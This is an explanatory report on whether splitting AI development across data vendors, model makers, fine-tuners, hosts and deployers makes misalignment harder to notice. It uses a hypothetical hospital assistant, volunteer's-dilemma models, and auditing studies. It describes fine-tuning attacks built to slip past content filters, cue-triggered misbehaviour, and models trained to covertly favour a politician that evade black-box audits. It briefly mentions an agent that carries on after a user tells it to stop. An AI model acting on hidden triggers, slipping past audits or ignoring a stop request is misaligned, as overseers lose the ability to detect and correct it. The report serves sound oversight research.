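# Whether distributed AI development pipelines make misalignment harder to notice

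## Who builds an AI system and what each party can see

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as answering medical questions or writing code. Developers build them in stages. They collect data, train a large model on it, train that model further for particular uses, and connect the result to users and other software. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can pay that, so the rest start from a model someone else has trained.

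A model is misaligned when it behaves against the intentions of its developers and users for reasons other than a lack of ability. For example, a chatbot is misaligned if it can list a drug's side effects but leaves them out when a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe it. Getting a sum wrong because it cannot do arithmetic would not count. In a distributed pipeline, different organisations carry out the stages from data to deployment, and each sees part of the system. An integrated developer carries out all or nearly all of the stages itself. Whether misalignment goes unnoticed more often, or for longer, in a distributed pipeline depends first on what each party can see.

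### One product and the companies behind it

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that answers its doctors' questions about treatment. Several details of this hypothetical case come from a similar hospital chatbot example in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025).

The work starts with a data vendor, which sells training material. One customer buys general text, and another buys a few thousand medical questions with answers written by clinicians. Suppose that some of those clinicians rely on one drug manufacturer's brochures, so that their answers play down the side effects of its products without anyone intending it. Even a careful vendor may not know everything about its data. Sheh and Geappen explain that the compiler of a very large web dataset often supplies only a list of links. The owners of the linked pages can change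 or delete them before the next customer downloads the set.

A second company uses the general text to train the base model, which later parties adapt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds. The base model, as the term is used here, usually includes some safety training that the company adds before release. In this example, the company publishes the parameters for anyone to download and change, which makes the model open-weight.

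A medical software firm downloads a base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case medical answers from a vendor. The firm tests the resulting model, called a derivative, on medical exam questions, and it does better than the base model. The exam doesn't test whether the derivative mentions the side effects of one manufacturer's products as readily as those of another's.

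The firm could also have fine-tuned the model through an API, which lets a customer use a model, and sometimes fine-tune it, without holding its parameters. The base-model company would then have kept the fine-tuned model and the medical answers used to train it on its own computers. OpenAI, for instance, stores the records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them.

A cloud company hosts the finished model, running it on its machines and passing questions and answers back and forth. The hospital is the deployer, the party that puts the system in front of users. The medical firm configures the product by writing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and connecting the assistant to the hospital's patient records. Configuration can itself change the assistant's behaviour. Sheh and Geappen describe software that silently switches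 to a generic model whenever the medical one is unavailable. A doctor would see a different sort of answer and have no way of knowing that a different model had written it.

Finally, an outside company runs a drug-interaction checker. The assistant sends it a request and uses the returned text in its answer. A model that takes several such steps with limited human oversight is an agent. The checker's supplier can affect what the agent does without having worked on the model.

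*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one company as upstream of another if it "provides inputs that materially enable" the other's AI work. The data vendor is upstream of the medical firm, and the hospital is downstream of both. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) sort the participants into six roles, from infrastructure and data providers to end users, and observe that they often document little about whom they depend on. One organisation can fill several roles, and an integrated developer fills nearly all of them.

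### What each party holds

The table lists what each party in the example normally holds. Contracts can change almost any entry in the last three columns.

| Party | Training data | Model parameters | Earlier versions | System prompt | User conversations | Tool logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | What it sold | No | No | No | No | No |
| Base-model company, open-weight release | For the base model | Base model | Of the base model | No | No | No |
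| Base-model company, if it serves the model through its own API | For the base model, plus uploaded fine-tuning files | Yes | Yes | Passes through; sometimes kept | Pass through; sometimes kept | Calls that pass through the API |
| Medical software firm | For fine-tuning | Only with an open-weight base | The published base model | Yes | Only if the hospital shares them | Only if the hospital shares them |
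| Cloud host | No | Stores a copy | Sometimes | Passes through; sometimes kept | Pass through; sometimes kept | Calls that pass through the host |
| Hospital | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Its own side of the exchange |
| Tool supplier | No | No | No | No | Only what a request contains | Requests it receives |
| **Integrated developer** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes, within its privacy terms** | **Yes, for its own tools** |

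Conversations and tool logs show what a model does. Training data and earlier versions help explain why, because an investigator can search the data for a cause or check whether the model behaved the same way before fine-tuning. In the example, the medical firm has the faulty training answers and the hospital has the conversations that reveal the fault. An integrated developer has both kinds of evidence. A base-model company that fine-tunes and serves models through its own API has nearly as much, so one party can have a fairly full view even in some distributed pipelines. The company that released the open-weight model has almost none of this evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people can run such models outside any monitored environment, and that a developer cannot recall them after release.

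The conversations column is the least predictable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not keep the content of API conversations by default, according to its *API and data retention*. However, it requires 30 days of retention for a group of its most capable models. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs.

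When a hospital uses a model through a cloud company, that company may keep the logs and never share them with the model's developer. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud business keeps conversations with three recent Claude models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. For most of the OpenAI models it hosts, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists these models). Developers also have no access to the accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

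These terms change quickly. When the first of the three Claude models launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to accept a setting that allowed it to share their conversations with the developer. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and shares nothing with the developer. Within a few months, the developer had lost the possibility of seeing how its model was used in a hospital, although neither the model nor the division of labour had changed.

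Outside tools add another gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the handling of data sent to third-party tools to the supplier's policies. A full record of what the assistant sent to the interaction checker, what the checker returned and what the doctor then read may exist only if the hospital keeps one.

### Noticing in four steps

Holding a log and noticing a problem are different things. Noticing, as the word is used here, takes four steps:

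1. A signal occurs. The assistant leaves out a side effect, and the omission leaves a trace in a conversation, a log or a test result.
2. Someone has access to the signal.
3. Someone recognises it as misalignment, and does not write it off as a slip or an odd turn of phrase.
4. The finding reaches a party able to act on it, for instance by retraining the model or withdrawing it.

The detection lag is the time between the first misbehaviour and the moment someone recognises it.

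A chain can break at any of these steps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that even where Anthropic retains conversations, its staff cannot read them by default. A person can look only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Anthropic presents the purpose mainly as finding patterns of misuse by customers, such as espionage or repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A doctor asking an ordinary question and getting a subtly slanted answer does not resemble that kind of misuse, so the developer could hold the evidence on its servers for a month and then delete it without anyone having read it.

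Some signals also appear only across many answers. One answer that omits a side effect looks like an oversight, but 300 such answers, all about one manufacturer, do not. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some risks show only across several interactions, such as an agent carrying on after a user has told it to stop. As a remedy, it describes automated monitoring across related conversations, in which the customer can see the full alert but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. This protects patients' privacy, but the people who know the model best cannot see the content, and the hospital that can see it may know little about AI.

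If a pharmacist at the hospital spots the pattern, the complaint goes to the medical firm. The firm may fix its own product without tracing the fault to the vendor, whose other customers then keep training on the same answers. A company can see its contractual partners and little beyond them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh called this limit the "accountability horizon" in 2023, as Cen and colleagues recount.

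This breakdown separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no party has the access needed to see the problem. The second is that no party recognizes the problem because none looks for it, which can be true even of a company with every log it needs. The third is that dividing the work causes the problem to be missed, which depends on whether it would have been noticed if one developer had done everything. Missing access or attention in a distributed pipeline isn't enough to establish this third claim, because an integrated developer can also train on slanted answers, test only on exam questions and leave its logs unread.

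Who should answer for harm, which scholars discuss as the problem of many hands, is a separate question from whether anyone notices the fault. A contract can name a liable party for a fault that nobody ever finds, and lawyers can argue for years over a fault that a hospital found on the first day. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user: a supplier keeps it to itself, probably for commercial reasons; the supplier does not know that it created the risk; or the risk arises only when several parties' components interact. All three are relevant to noticing faults, although the paper is about how to share out responsibility.

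### How divided the industry is

Cen and colleagues have made the largest map so far of the organisations involved. They began with 36 large model providers and ran Google searches for each one, month by month from November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". A language model then read each page twice and extracted every relationship between two organisations. The map runs to October 2026 and draws on over 13,000 documents. It contained about 9,700 organisations after the researchers merged duplicate names, and 4,520 after they also dropped those that appeared fewer than three times. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field and one had the wrong status. They could not check the sources for the other four, in some cases because the page had gone.

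The headline number includes investors, universities and government bodies as well as companies that build AI. Narrower counts of established ties between companies are more relevant here. Ties concerning models involve 1,204 companies, and ties concerning data involve 559. These ties can form chains. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, which puts it two steps away from the developer.

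The map also shows that a tenth of the companies account for about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. Many separate products therefore depend on the same few suppliers, and one upstream fault could surface in many places at once. That might make the fault harder to trace, or easier to spot because more people would run into it. The map doesn't show which, because it records business relationships and not what anyone noticed.

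Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their map leans towards large model providers and publicly announced deals, and that it relies mostly on English-language sources. It would probably miss the invented medical firm, which downloaded a free model, signed no agreement with the developer and had no deal to announce. The map is therefore likely to be weakest in the part of the industry where the base-model company sees least.

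In the same data, some of the firms that come closest to doing everything themselves still use outside suppliers. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has supplied OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The definition of an integrated developer is therefore worded as "nearly all of the stages", and in practice developers differ in how much of the work they divide with others.

### The comparison the question needs

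A direct test would introduce the same kind of misbehaviour into a distributed pipeline and an integrated one, then compare how often and how quickly the people working in each notice it. The two would need similar budgets, staff and numbers of users, since a large company may catch more because it has more people looking. Few studies make this comparison. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their internal records private, and outside researchers can seldom introduce a fault into a real pipeline.

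Most of the available evidence comes from studies that vary one factor, such as whether an investigator can see the training data, or from descriptions of distributed products without a comparable integrated product. Reports of real incidents also include only the faults that somebody eventually noticed, so a type of pipeline with few known incidents may be safe, or its faults may be very hard to notice.

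## Arguments that division hides misbehaviour, and arguments that it exposes it

Few studies directly compare divided and undivided pipelines, so much of the debate rests on reasoning. Researchers have given three reasons to expect that division hides misbehaviour: faults can arise between components that different companies test, information degrades as companies pass it along, and each company has less reason to check when another might do it. The opposing argument is that a divided pipeline contains more people with their own reasons to look for misbehaviour. Most of this literature is about responsibility for harm, so applying it to whether people notice misbehaviour requires extra inferences, some of which are weak.

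### Faults that arise between components

A system can misbehave even though each of its parts passes its own tests. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call it a cascade when one component's output changes what the next one does, so that effects build up along the chain. Their example is a chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside company's classifier labels all this a sign of a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report, so a passing remark about stress is handled as a high-priority case.

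Each component arguably worked as intended. The database found relevant messages, the classifier was cautious, and the model followed the plan it received. Someone testing the model alone would give it a crisis scenario and find its reply suitable.

System prompts can combine in the same way. According to *Position is Power* (2025), every organisation in a chain can add standing instructions but sees only its own. In the hospital example, the base-model company might tell the assistant not to alarm people about their health, and the medical firm might tell it to keep answers short. Each instruction looks harmless alone, but together they could lead the assistant to leave out side effects.

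Engineers can take a part out of a modular product, test it and put it back. Neumann and Singh compare such a product to a salad, from which a cook can pick out one ingredient, and an AI supply chain to a blended soup. They argue that current audits suit modular products. Auditors of base models mostly test the model in isolation, or vary one component and hold the rest fixed. Auditors of finished applications look at the final output and treat everything behind it as a black box.

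This argument shows that division makes the cause of misbehaviour harder to find more than it shows that division makes misbehaviour harder to notice. Neumann and Singh accept that an audit of the whole application may show that something went wrong without showing which components produced it. The employer in their example could run the chatbot from end to end and see the needless report. It would miss only behaviour that its testers did not think to test. Testers may miss more with agents, which can choose their tools while running and so combine them in ways nobody has tested.

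The argument also applies to an integrated developer whose teams each test their own component, although such a developer has the advantage that it can rerun the whole system with a single part swapped and see what changes. Neumann and Singh offer a conceptual analysis and do not measure how often cascades occur or who catches them.

### What companies lose when they pass information along

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models limited visibility mathematically. It represents a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from one component to another that someone made from it. In the hospital example, an arrow runs from the general web text to the base model, and arrows run from the base model and the clinicians' answers to the medical derivative. The base model and the clinicians' answers are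 the derivative's parents, and the web text is a more distant ancestor.

If a company can see only a certain number of arrows back, any link between ancestors beyond that point is a "hidden interaction". For instance, the data vendor might have taken some of its medical questions from the same web text that the base model learned from. The medical firm would treat the two as separate sources. Its derivative could be overconfident where they overlap, and the firm would have no reason to test for that.

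The paper's first theorem is about local linear explanations, a common way to explain a system's output in a particular case. They estimate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, using the best straight-line approximation to the system's behaviour near that case. For example, a hiring tool might score applicants using text that another company's software extracts from their CVs. Anyone with access to the whole system can estimate the explanation for a score directly by trying many small changes. The hiring tool's maker can do this only for its own part, so it must get a similar estimate from its supplier and multiply the two, following the chain rule of calculus.

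Every estimate contains some error, and multiplication compounds it. For a straight chain of d components, the theorem says that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) × E + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where E is the error in the explanation at the upstream end. The constants C₃ and C₄ depend on how noisy the estimates are and how strongly the components react to their inputs. If C₃ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

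Hopkins and colleagues then built supply chains out of small neural networks trained on artificial data, and explained the same decisions both ways. The combined explanations diverged more from the direct ones as the chains grew longer and each component had more suppliers. Someone seeking a different decision would have had to change more about themselves if they followed a combined explanation than if they followed the direct one.

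This is close to the comparison the question needs, because the systems are identical and only access differs. However, it concerns the loss of numerical detail, and a verbal warning such as "The assistant leaves out this manufacturer's side effects" can pass through five companies intact. The theorem also treats errors as random noise, whereas a supplier with a reputation to protect may bias its account in its own favour. A downstream company can also avoid the problem by querying its supplier's model directly. Hopkins and colleagues assume that it usually won't, since one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of paid queries.

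Their second result concerns design choices that a downstream company inherits. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds mostly appear against water in the photographs, so a classifier can rely on the background. They first trained base models under fairness constraints of varying strength, which penalised the models for treating the two backgrounds differently. They then fine-tuned each model under a second constraint, which could differ from the first.

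Fine-tuning could undo the upstream constraint, so a company testing only for that property might conclude that the constraint no longer had any effect. But the stronger the upstream constraint had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned model, and it affected this trade-off more than the downstream constraint did. A second theorem explains why in a simplified case, where fine-tuning only reweights features the base model has already learned. Undoing the upstream constraint takes large weights, but the downstream company's own constraint limits how large they can be.

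Testers who measure one property at a time can therefore miss an inherited influence. Models that an integrated developer derives from its own base model would inherit it too, but that developer would know about the constraint and could retrain the base model without it. The experiment used fairness rules and bird photographs, so it does not show whether a misaligned tendency in a language model leaves a similar trace.

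### Why each company may leave the checking to others

A company that could see a fault may still not look for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to tell who is to blame when many people contribute to a computer system that causes harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the idea to machine learning. It recounts the four levels at which she saw the problem: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of other people's software; finished programs depend on other programs; and a fault in the hardware can look like a fault in the code.

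A large integrated developer already divides its decisions and has separate engineering groups. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of the conditions under which nobody answers for AI, lists diluted responsibility inside an organisation as well as gaps between organisations. Splitting the work among companies may dilute responsibility further. Cen and colleagues cite two 2023 studies on this point. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued that responsibility for modular AI systems falls on many actors, not one organisation. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers, who took responsibility only for their own component.

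All this work starts from a harm that people already know about. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms an addressable technical challenge. To apply the argument to noticing faults, one has to add that people who do not expect to answer for a fault have less reason to look for it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced a standard game theory model that formalises this step.

Suppose N companies could each pay c to run a check that is certain to find the fault. If at least one does, every company gains b, which is more than c. If none does, they gain nothing. Each company would therefore rather another one paid for the check.

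In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every company skips the check with the same probability, q, and none can do better by behaving differently. A company that checks gets b − c for certain. A company that skips gets b unless the other N − 1 companies all skip too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two options must be worth the same, or every company would choose the better one:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

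This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N companies skip the check is q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives the results for a check that costs a fifth of what it is worth, so that c/b = 0.2.

| Companies | Chance that a given company checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

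A company on its own always checks, because the check is worth more than it costs and the company has nobody else to wait for. If that company represents an integrated developer, division itself causes the failure in this model, because every company in the group had the access to find the fault and would have checked if it had been alone.

In experiments, people follow only half of this prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that groups without any volunteer also became rarer. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, offered each member of a group 10 euros if at least one of them volunteered. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when volunteering cost 5 euros and 41% when it cost 8 euros. All 16 of the larger groups, with 15 to about 100 members,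 had at least one.

Differences between people may explain this. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment in which one participant steadily lost money until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders paid at once. When there were two or four bystanders, each tended to wait, yet the victim got help sooner and more often than with only one. About 30% of participants never helped, so a victim whose only bystander was one of them got no help.

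The same could be true of companies. If 30% of them never check, however large the benefit, an integrated developer has a 30% chance of being one of them, while the chance that four companies drawn at random all never check is less than 1%. The volunteer's dilemma favours the integrated developer partly because it assumes that every company cares equally. Experiments with students playing for a few euros are a poor guide to how often companies fail to check, but they show how much the result depends on that assumption.

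Checks also cost some companies more than others. The medical firm can compare its derivative with the base model far more cheaply than the hospital can. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that unequal groups can escape the problem. Companies can also coordinate by contract. The game has N other equilibria, in each of which exactly one company checks, and a contract that names the tester selects one of them. The figures in the table assume that companies have the same costs and do not coordinate.

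### Why more companies may notice more

The simplest argument for division drops the free-riding and lets every company check. Suppose that k companies check independently and each has a probability p of catching the fault. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one catches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If five companies each independently catch 30% of faults, together they catch 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Open-source programmers make a similar argument when they say that many eyes find bugs.

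The figure holds only if the companies catch faults independently of one another. Suppose that half of all faults are invisible to every company, because they all use the same kind of test, and that each company catches 60% of the other half. Each still catches 30% overall, but five together catch about 49%, and no number of companies can catch more than 50%. If all five run exactly the same test, they catch 30%, the same as one company.

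*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes how AI companies keep adopting the same base models, training data and architectures, which spreads the same errors among their products. If a hospital and a medical firm both use the same popular model to grade the assistant's answers, their two checks may amount to only one. The paper also warns that an integrated developer that relies on a single architecture is more exposed to systematic errors. Dividing development among companies may therefore reduce shared bias, but only if they use different methods.

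Dividing the work among companies also makes it harder for any one of them to hide a finding. The paper describes an invented healthcare case involving a speech-recognition supplier, a company whose model predicts sepsis, a patient-records platform and several hospitals. The speech supplier releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. Those errors enter the patients' records, and the sepsis model starts to underestimate some patients' risk. The problem is a lack of ability rather than misalignment, but the companies would have the same information about a misaligned model.

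If one firm owns the whole chain, it knows about every component and can test updates in stages before release. But it has little incentive to admit fault and can blame hospitals for using the product wrongly. If an independent company runs the records platform, it can see both the changes in the models and their effects in the clinics, and the fault is not its own. If each hospital buys every product separately, the sepsis company may never learn that the speech supplier exists. An independent company therefore helps most when it can see both the model changes and their effects. This is a thought experiment, with no figures for how often an integrated firm conceals a fault or an independent one reports it.

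### The assumptions that decide between them

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a single check always works, and the independent-checks formula assumes that everyone checks. Relaxing both assumptions gives a less tidy result. If the cost of checking is still a fifth of the benefit but each check catches the fault only half the time, then by the same reasoning as before, a company gains from checking only when the chance that all the others miss the fault is above c/(pb), which here is 0.4. At exactly 0.4, it is indifferent.

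A single company that checks once misses the fault 50% of the time. Two companies will both find it worthwhile to check, and together they miss it 25% of the time. With five companies, free-riding raises the figure to 32%, and it approaches 40% as more companies join. Division therefore beats a single check at every size, but two or three companies do better than twenty. If each check instead catches the fault 90% of the time, a lone company misses 10% of faults, two companies miss 5%, and five miss 15%, so dividing the work among five companies is worse than leaving it with one.

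An integrated developer can also check more than once. If each check catches 50% of faults, a second independent check is worth more to the developer than it costs, and the developer then misses 25% of faults, the same as the two companies. The comparison then depends on whether two teams with the same employer, tools and training data are as independent as two separate firms.

How hard the fault is to find also matters. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models voters who each decide how much effort to spend on establishing a fact and who share what they find with their contacts. When voters have more contacts, each voter searches less. For easy facts, having more searchers to hear from more than makes up for this, and more voters end up informed. For hard facts, which usually take sustained effort, fewer do. A fact counts as easy if, as a search continues without success,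 further effort becomes less productive relative to its cost, and as hard if it becomes more productive.

By analogy, division might help expose an assistant that insults patients but hide one whose slant shows only across 300 answers. The analogy is loose, because Ginzburg's voters share everything they learn, and companies often do not. If companies never share their findings, none can rely on another's check, which removes free-riding but also most of the benefit of having other companies look.

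Several kinds of data would help decide between these models. Test records could show whether companies run fewer checks when they know a supplier has already tested a model, as free-riding predicts. To measure independence, researchers could plant the same faults in a model and give it to several companies. If two companies each catch 30% of the faults and their checks are independent, about 9% of the faults should appear in both companies' results. An overlap near 30% would mean the second company finds almost nothing the first missed. Experiments that vary an auditor's access can help estimate p, the power of a single check.

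Evidence about suppression is harder to get, because the public never learns of a finding that a company keeps hidden. Internal records released in lawsuits or official inquiries could show how long a company knew about a fault before it told anyone.

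## Experiments on what an auditor finds with partial access

How much a company gains from checking a model depends on how often a single check catches a fault, which depends partly on what the auditor can see. Researchers measure this by planting a fault in a model, giving an auditor some of the evidence and counting how often the auditor finds the fault. In most of these experiments the auditor is an AI agent. Unlike a person, an agent can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times without remembering the answer.

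### One auditor with different kinds of access

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) came closest to varying an auditor's access the way a pipeline divides it. In its setting, a company with a fine-tuning API wants to know whether a customer's fine-tuned model is harmful before anyone uses it. The company has the customer's training file and the model from before and after fine-tuning.

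The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's API. They made eight of them harmful by reproducing published attacks whose training examples look innocent individually and so pass an ordinary content filter. Several of these models behave well unless a prompt has a particular cue or format, and one learned to misbehave from lists of numbers that a misaligned model had produced (an effect called subliminal learning). The other five models were harmless, and their training data included questions about proteins and texts in Kashmiri.

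The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the experiment, it could use some or all of these tools:

- read individual training examples;
- send the same question to the earlier and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers;
- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests and see how often a model complied;
- run a tailored version of that benchmark, rewriting the requests to suit what it had found in the training data;
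- get another model's summary of the whole training file;
- write and run computer code.

At the end of each audit, the auditor gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. For each combination of tools, the researchers audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

An auditor flags a model when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful models but also flags more harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models flagged, and detection rates are comparable only when this rate is the same. The table gives detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, along with the party in the hospital example whose access is closest to the auditor's.

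| Auditor's access | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% | Closest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | Hospital |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | Outside tester |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | Data vendor |
| Data and querying | 20.3% | 40.4% | Medical firm, or the company whose API it uses |
| Data, querying and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | The same |
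| Data, querying and tailored benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | The same |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | The same, or an integrated developer |

Some of these matches are loose. The querying auditor could also question the earlier model, which a hospital doesn't have, so in that respect the 1.4% figure overstates how well a hospital would do. But the auditor finished after about 20 steps, whereas a hospital sees thousands of real conversations. The benchmark auditor could also test the earlier model, which an outside tester might not have. The data vendor may know its own data but not what else the customer added.

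*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines levels of access by what an investigator holds rather than who the investigator is, because the same party can hold different evidence in different incidents. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never comes up in testing.

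Integrated developers have the evidence in the bottom four rows, but so does a medical firm with an open-weight base model or, if the firm uses an API instead, the company that provides it. The results therefore separate parties that can connect the data with the model from those that can't, and a distributed pipeline can contain both.

Auditors can use the training data to decide what to test. Many of the harmful models looked fairly safe on standard questions and misbehaved only when the auditor imitated the form of the training examples. The auditor would read a few examples, guess what behavior a model would learn from them, and test for it in both models. Similarly, a tester who had read the clinicians' answers in the hospital example would know to ask about one manufacturer's drugs. The same tactic suits conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when a prompt resembles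 the bad training examples.

### Separate checks and pooled ones

Suppose that the data vendor checks only the training data, an outside tester runs only the standard benchmark, and the two never speak. If they raise alarms independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a harmful model is

1 − (1 − 0.231) × (1 − 0.194) ≈ 0.38.

Their false alarms also add up. Each wrongly flags 1% of harmless models, so together they flag 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

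A single auditor with the data, querying and the standard benchmark catches 35.6% at a 1% false positive rate. The two separate checkers catch 38% at a 2% rate. Interpolating linearly between the single auditor's results at 1% and 5% gives about 41% at 2%, a lead of about five audits out of 160. Collecting the evidence in one place therefore does not clearly work better than having two companies each flag problems separately.

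The auditor catches more when the data guide the tests. With the tailored benchmark, it catches 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate, and about 50% at 2% by the same straight-line estimate. The separate checkers would catch less than this between them, whether or not they are independent. They would catch 23.1% + 19.4% = 42.5% if they never caught the same model, and 23.1% if they overlapped completely.

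However, tailored tests have an advantage only when false alarms have to be rare. At a 5% false positive rate, the tailored benchmark does no better than the standard one. A company that audits thousands of customers' models needs a low rate, because every false alarm delays a legitimate customer. A hospital that buys one assistant could tolerate a higher rate.

The tester may also need very little information from whoever holds the data. A vendor that had found the slant could tell a tester "ask about this manufacturer" without sharing a file or a model. If a hint like that were enough, companies in a distributed pipeline could get much of the benefit of pooling by talking to each other.

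*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that hints helped auditors little in detecting a hidden loyalty. The researchers trained models to covertly favour a particular politician, but only in conversations with users who held certain extreme views. Auditors with different amounts of information then tried five prompting techniques to draw out the loyalty. Those who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did those who also knew the circumstances in which it appeared. Once auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, but most techniques still failed on most models. When the researchers diluted the training examples that taught the loyalty with ordinary conversations, no technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts.

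Looking at the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. In the most diluted set, where about 3% of the conversations were bad, it gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was bad. In the least diluted set, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were bad. Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one bad conversation is enough to start an investigation. The samples are tiny, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique, model and hint, and someone who expected the check could write training data that is less obviously bad. Still, in both experiments the party with the training data was in a better position to find the problem than the party with only the finished model.

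Repeating a check can also improve it. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits that could only use the data and query the model, then had a further auditor read all ten reports, investigate for itself and give the final score. This caught 49.4% of harmful models without any false positives, against 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job had cost $120. Pooling the reports helped a great deal even though the ten auditors were copies of one model looking at the same evidence, which made them much less independent than ten companies would be. This favours any organisation that can check repeatedly and read all the results, whether it is an integrated developer or an API company.

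### How far to trust the figures

With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so two or three unusually high scores among them can raise the threshold enough to eliminate most detections. This probably explains why detection at 1% fell from 47.7% to 4.2% when the auditor with the tailored benchmark also received the summary of the training file, then rose to 56.2% when it could also run code. At a 5% false positive rate, the detection rates for the same three combinations were 57.6%, 59.5% and 60.1%.

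The ranking among the best-equipped auditors therefore means little. The auditor with all tools did worse than the one with only the data (81% against 85%) on another measure, the chance that a harmful model gets a higher score than a harmless one. The gap between the auditor that could only query the model and all the others is much larger and holds at both thresholds.

The way the experiment counts mistakes is a more serious problem for the hospital example. Some alarms about the harmless models were partly right. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful, and the auditor marked down the protein model because it took the training data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues count all of these as false positives because they set out to catch customers who mean harm. Nobody means harm in the hospital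 example. An auditor that noticed an accidental slant would lose points under this scoring, so the figures are better evidence about sabotage than about accidents. Most of the attacks also remove a model's safeguards against harmful requests, and the benchmark measures that removal, so it would not register an assistant that leaves out side effects.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably catch more. It is hard to say whether they would improve equally in every row of the table. The gap between the hospital and the medical firm might narrow if a better auditor could guess the right question without seeing the data, or widen if it could learn more from the data.

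### What an auditor can do without the parameters

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the hospital is nearly as helpless as the 1.4% detection rate for querying suggests. The researchers trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate each one. The agent had no training data and no earlier version of the model to compare with, but the researchers varied its tools. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

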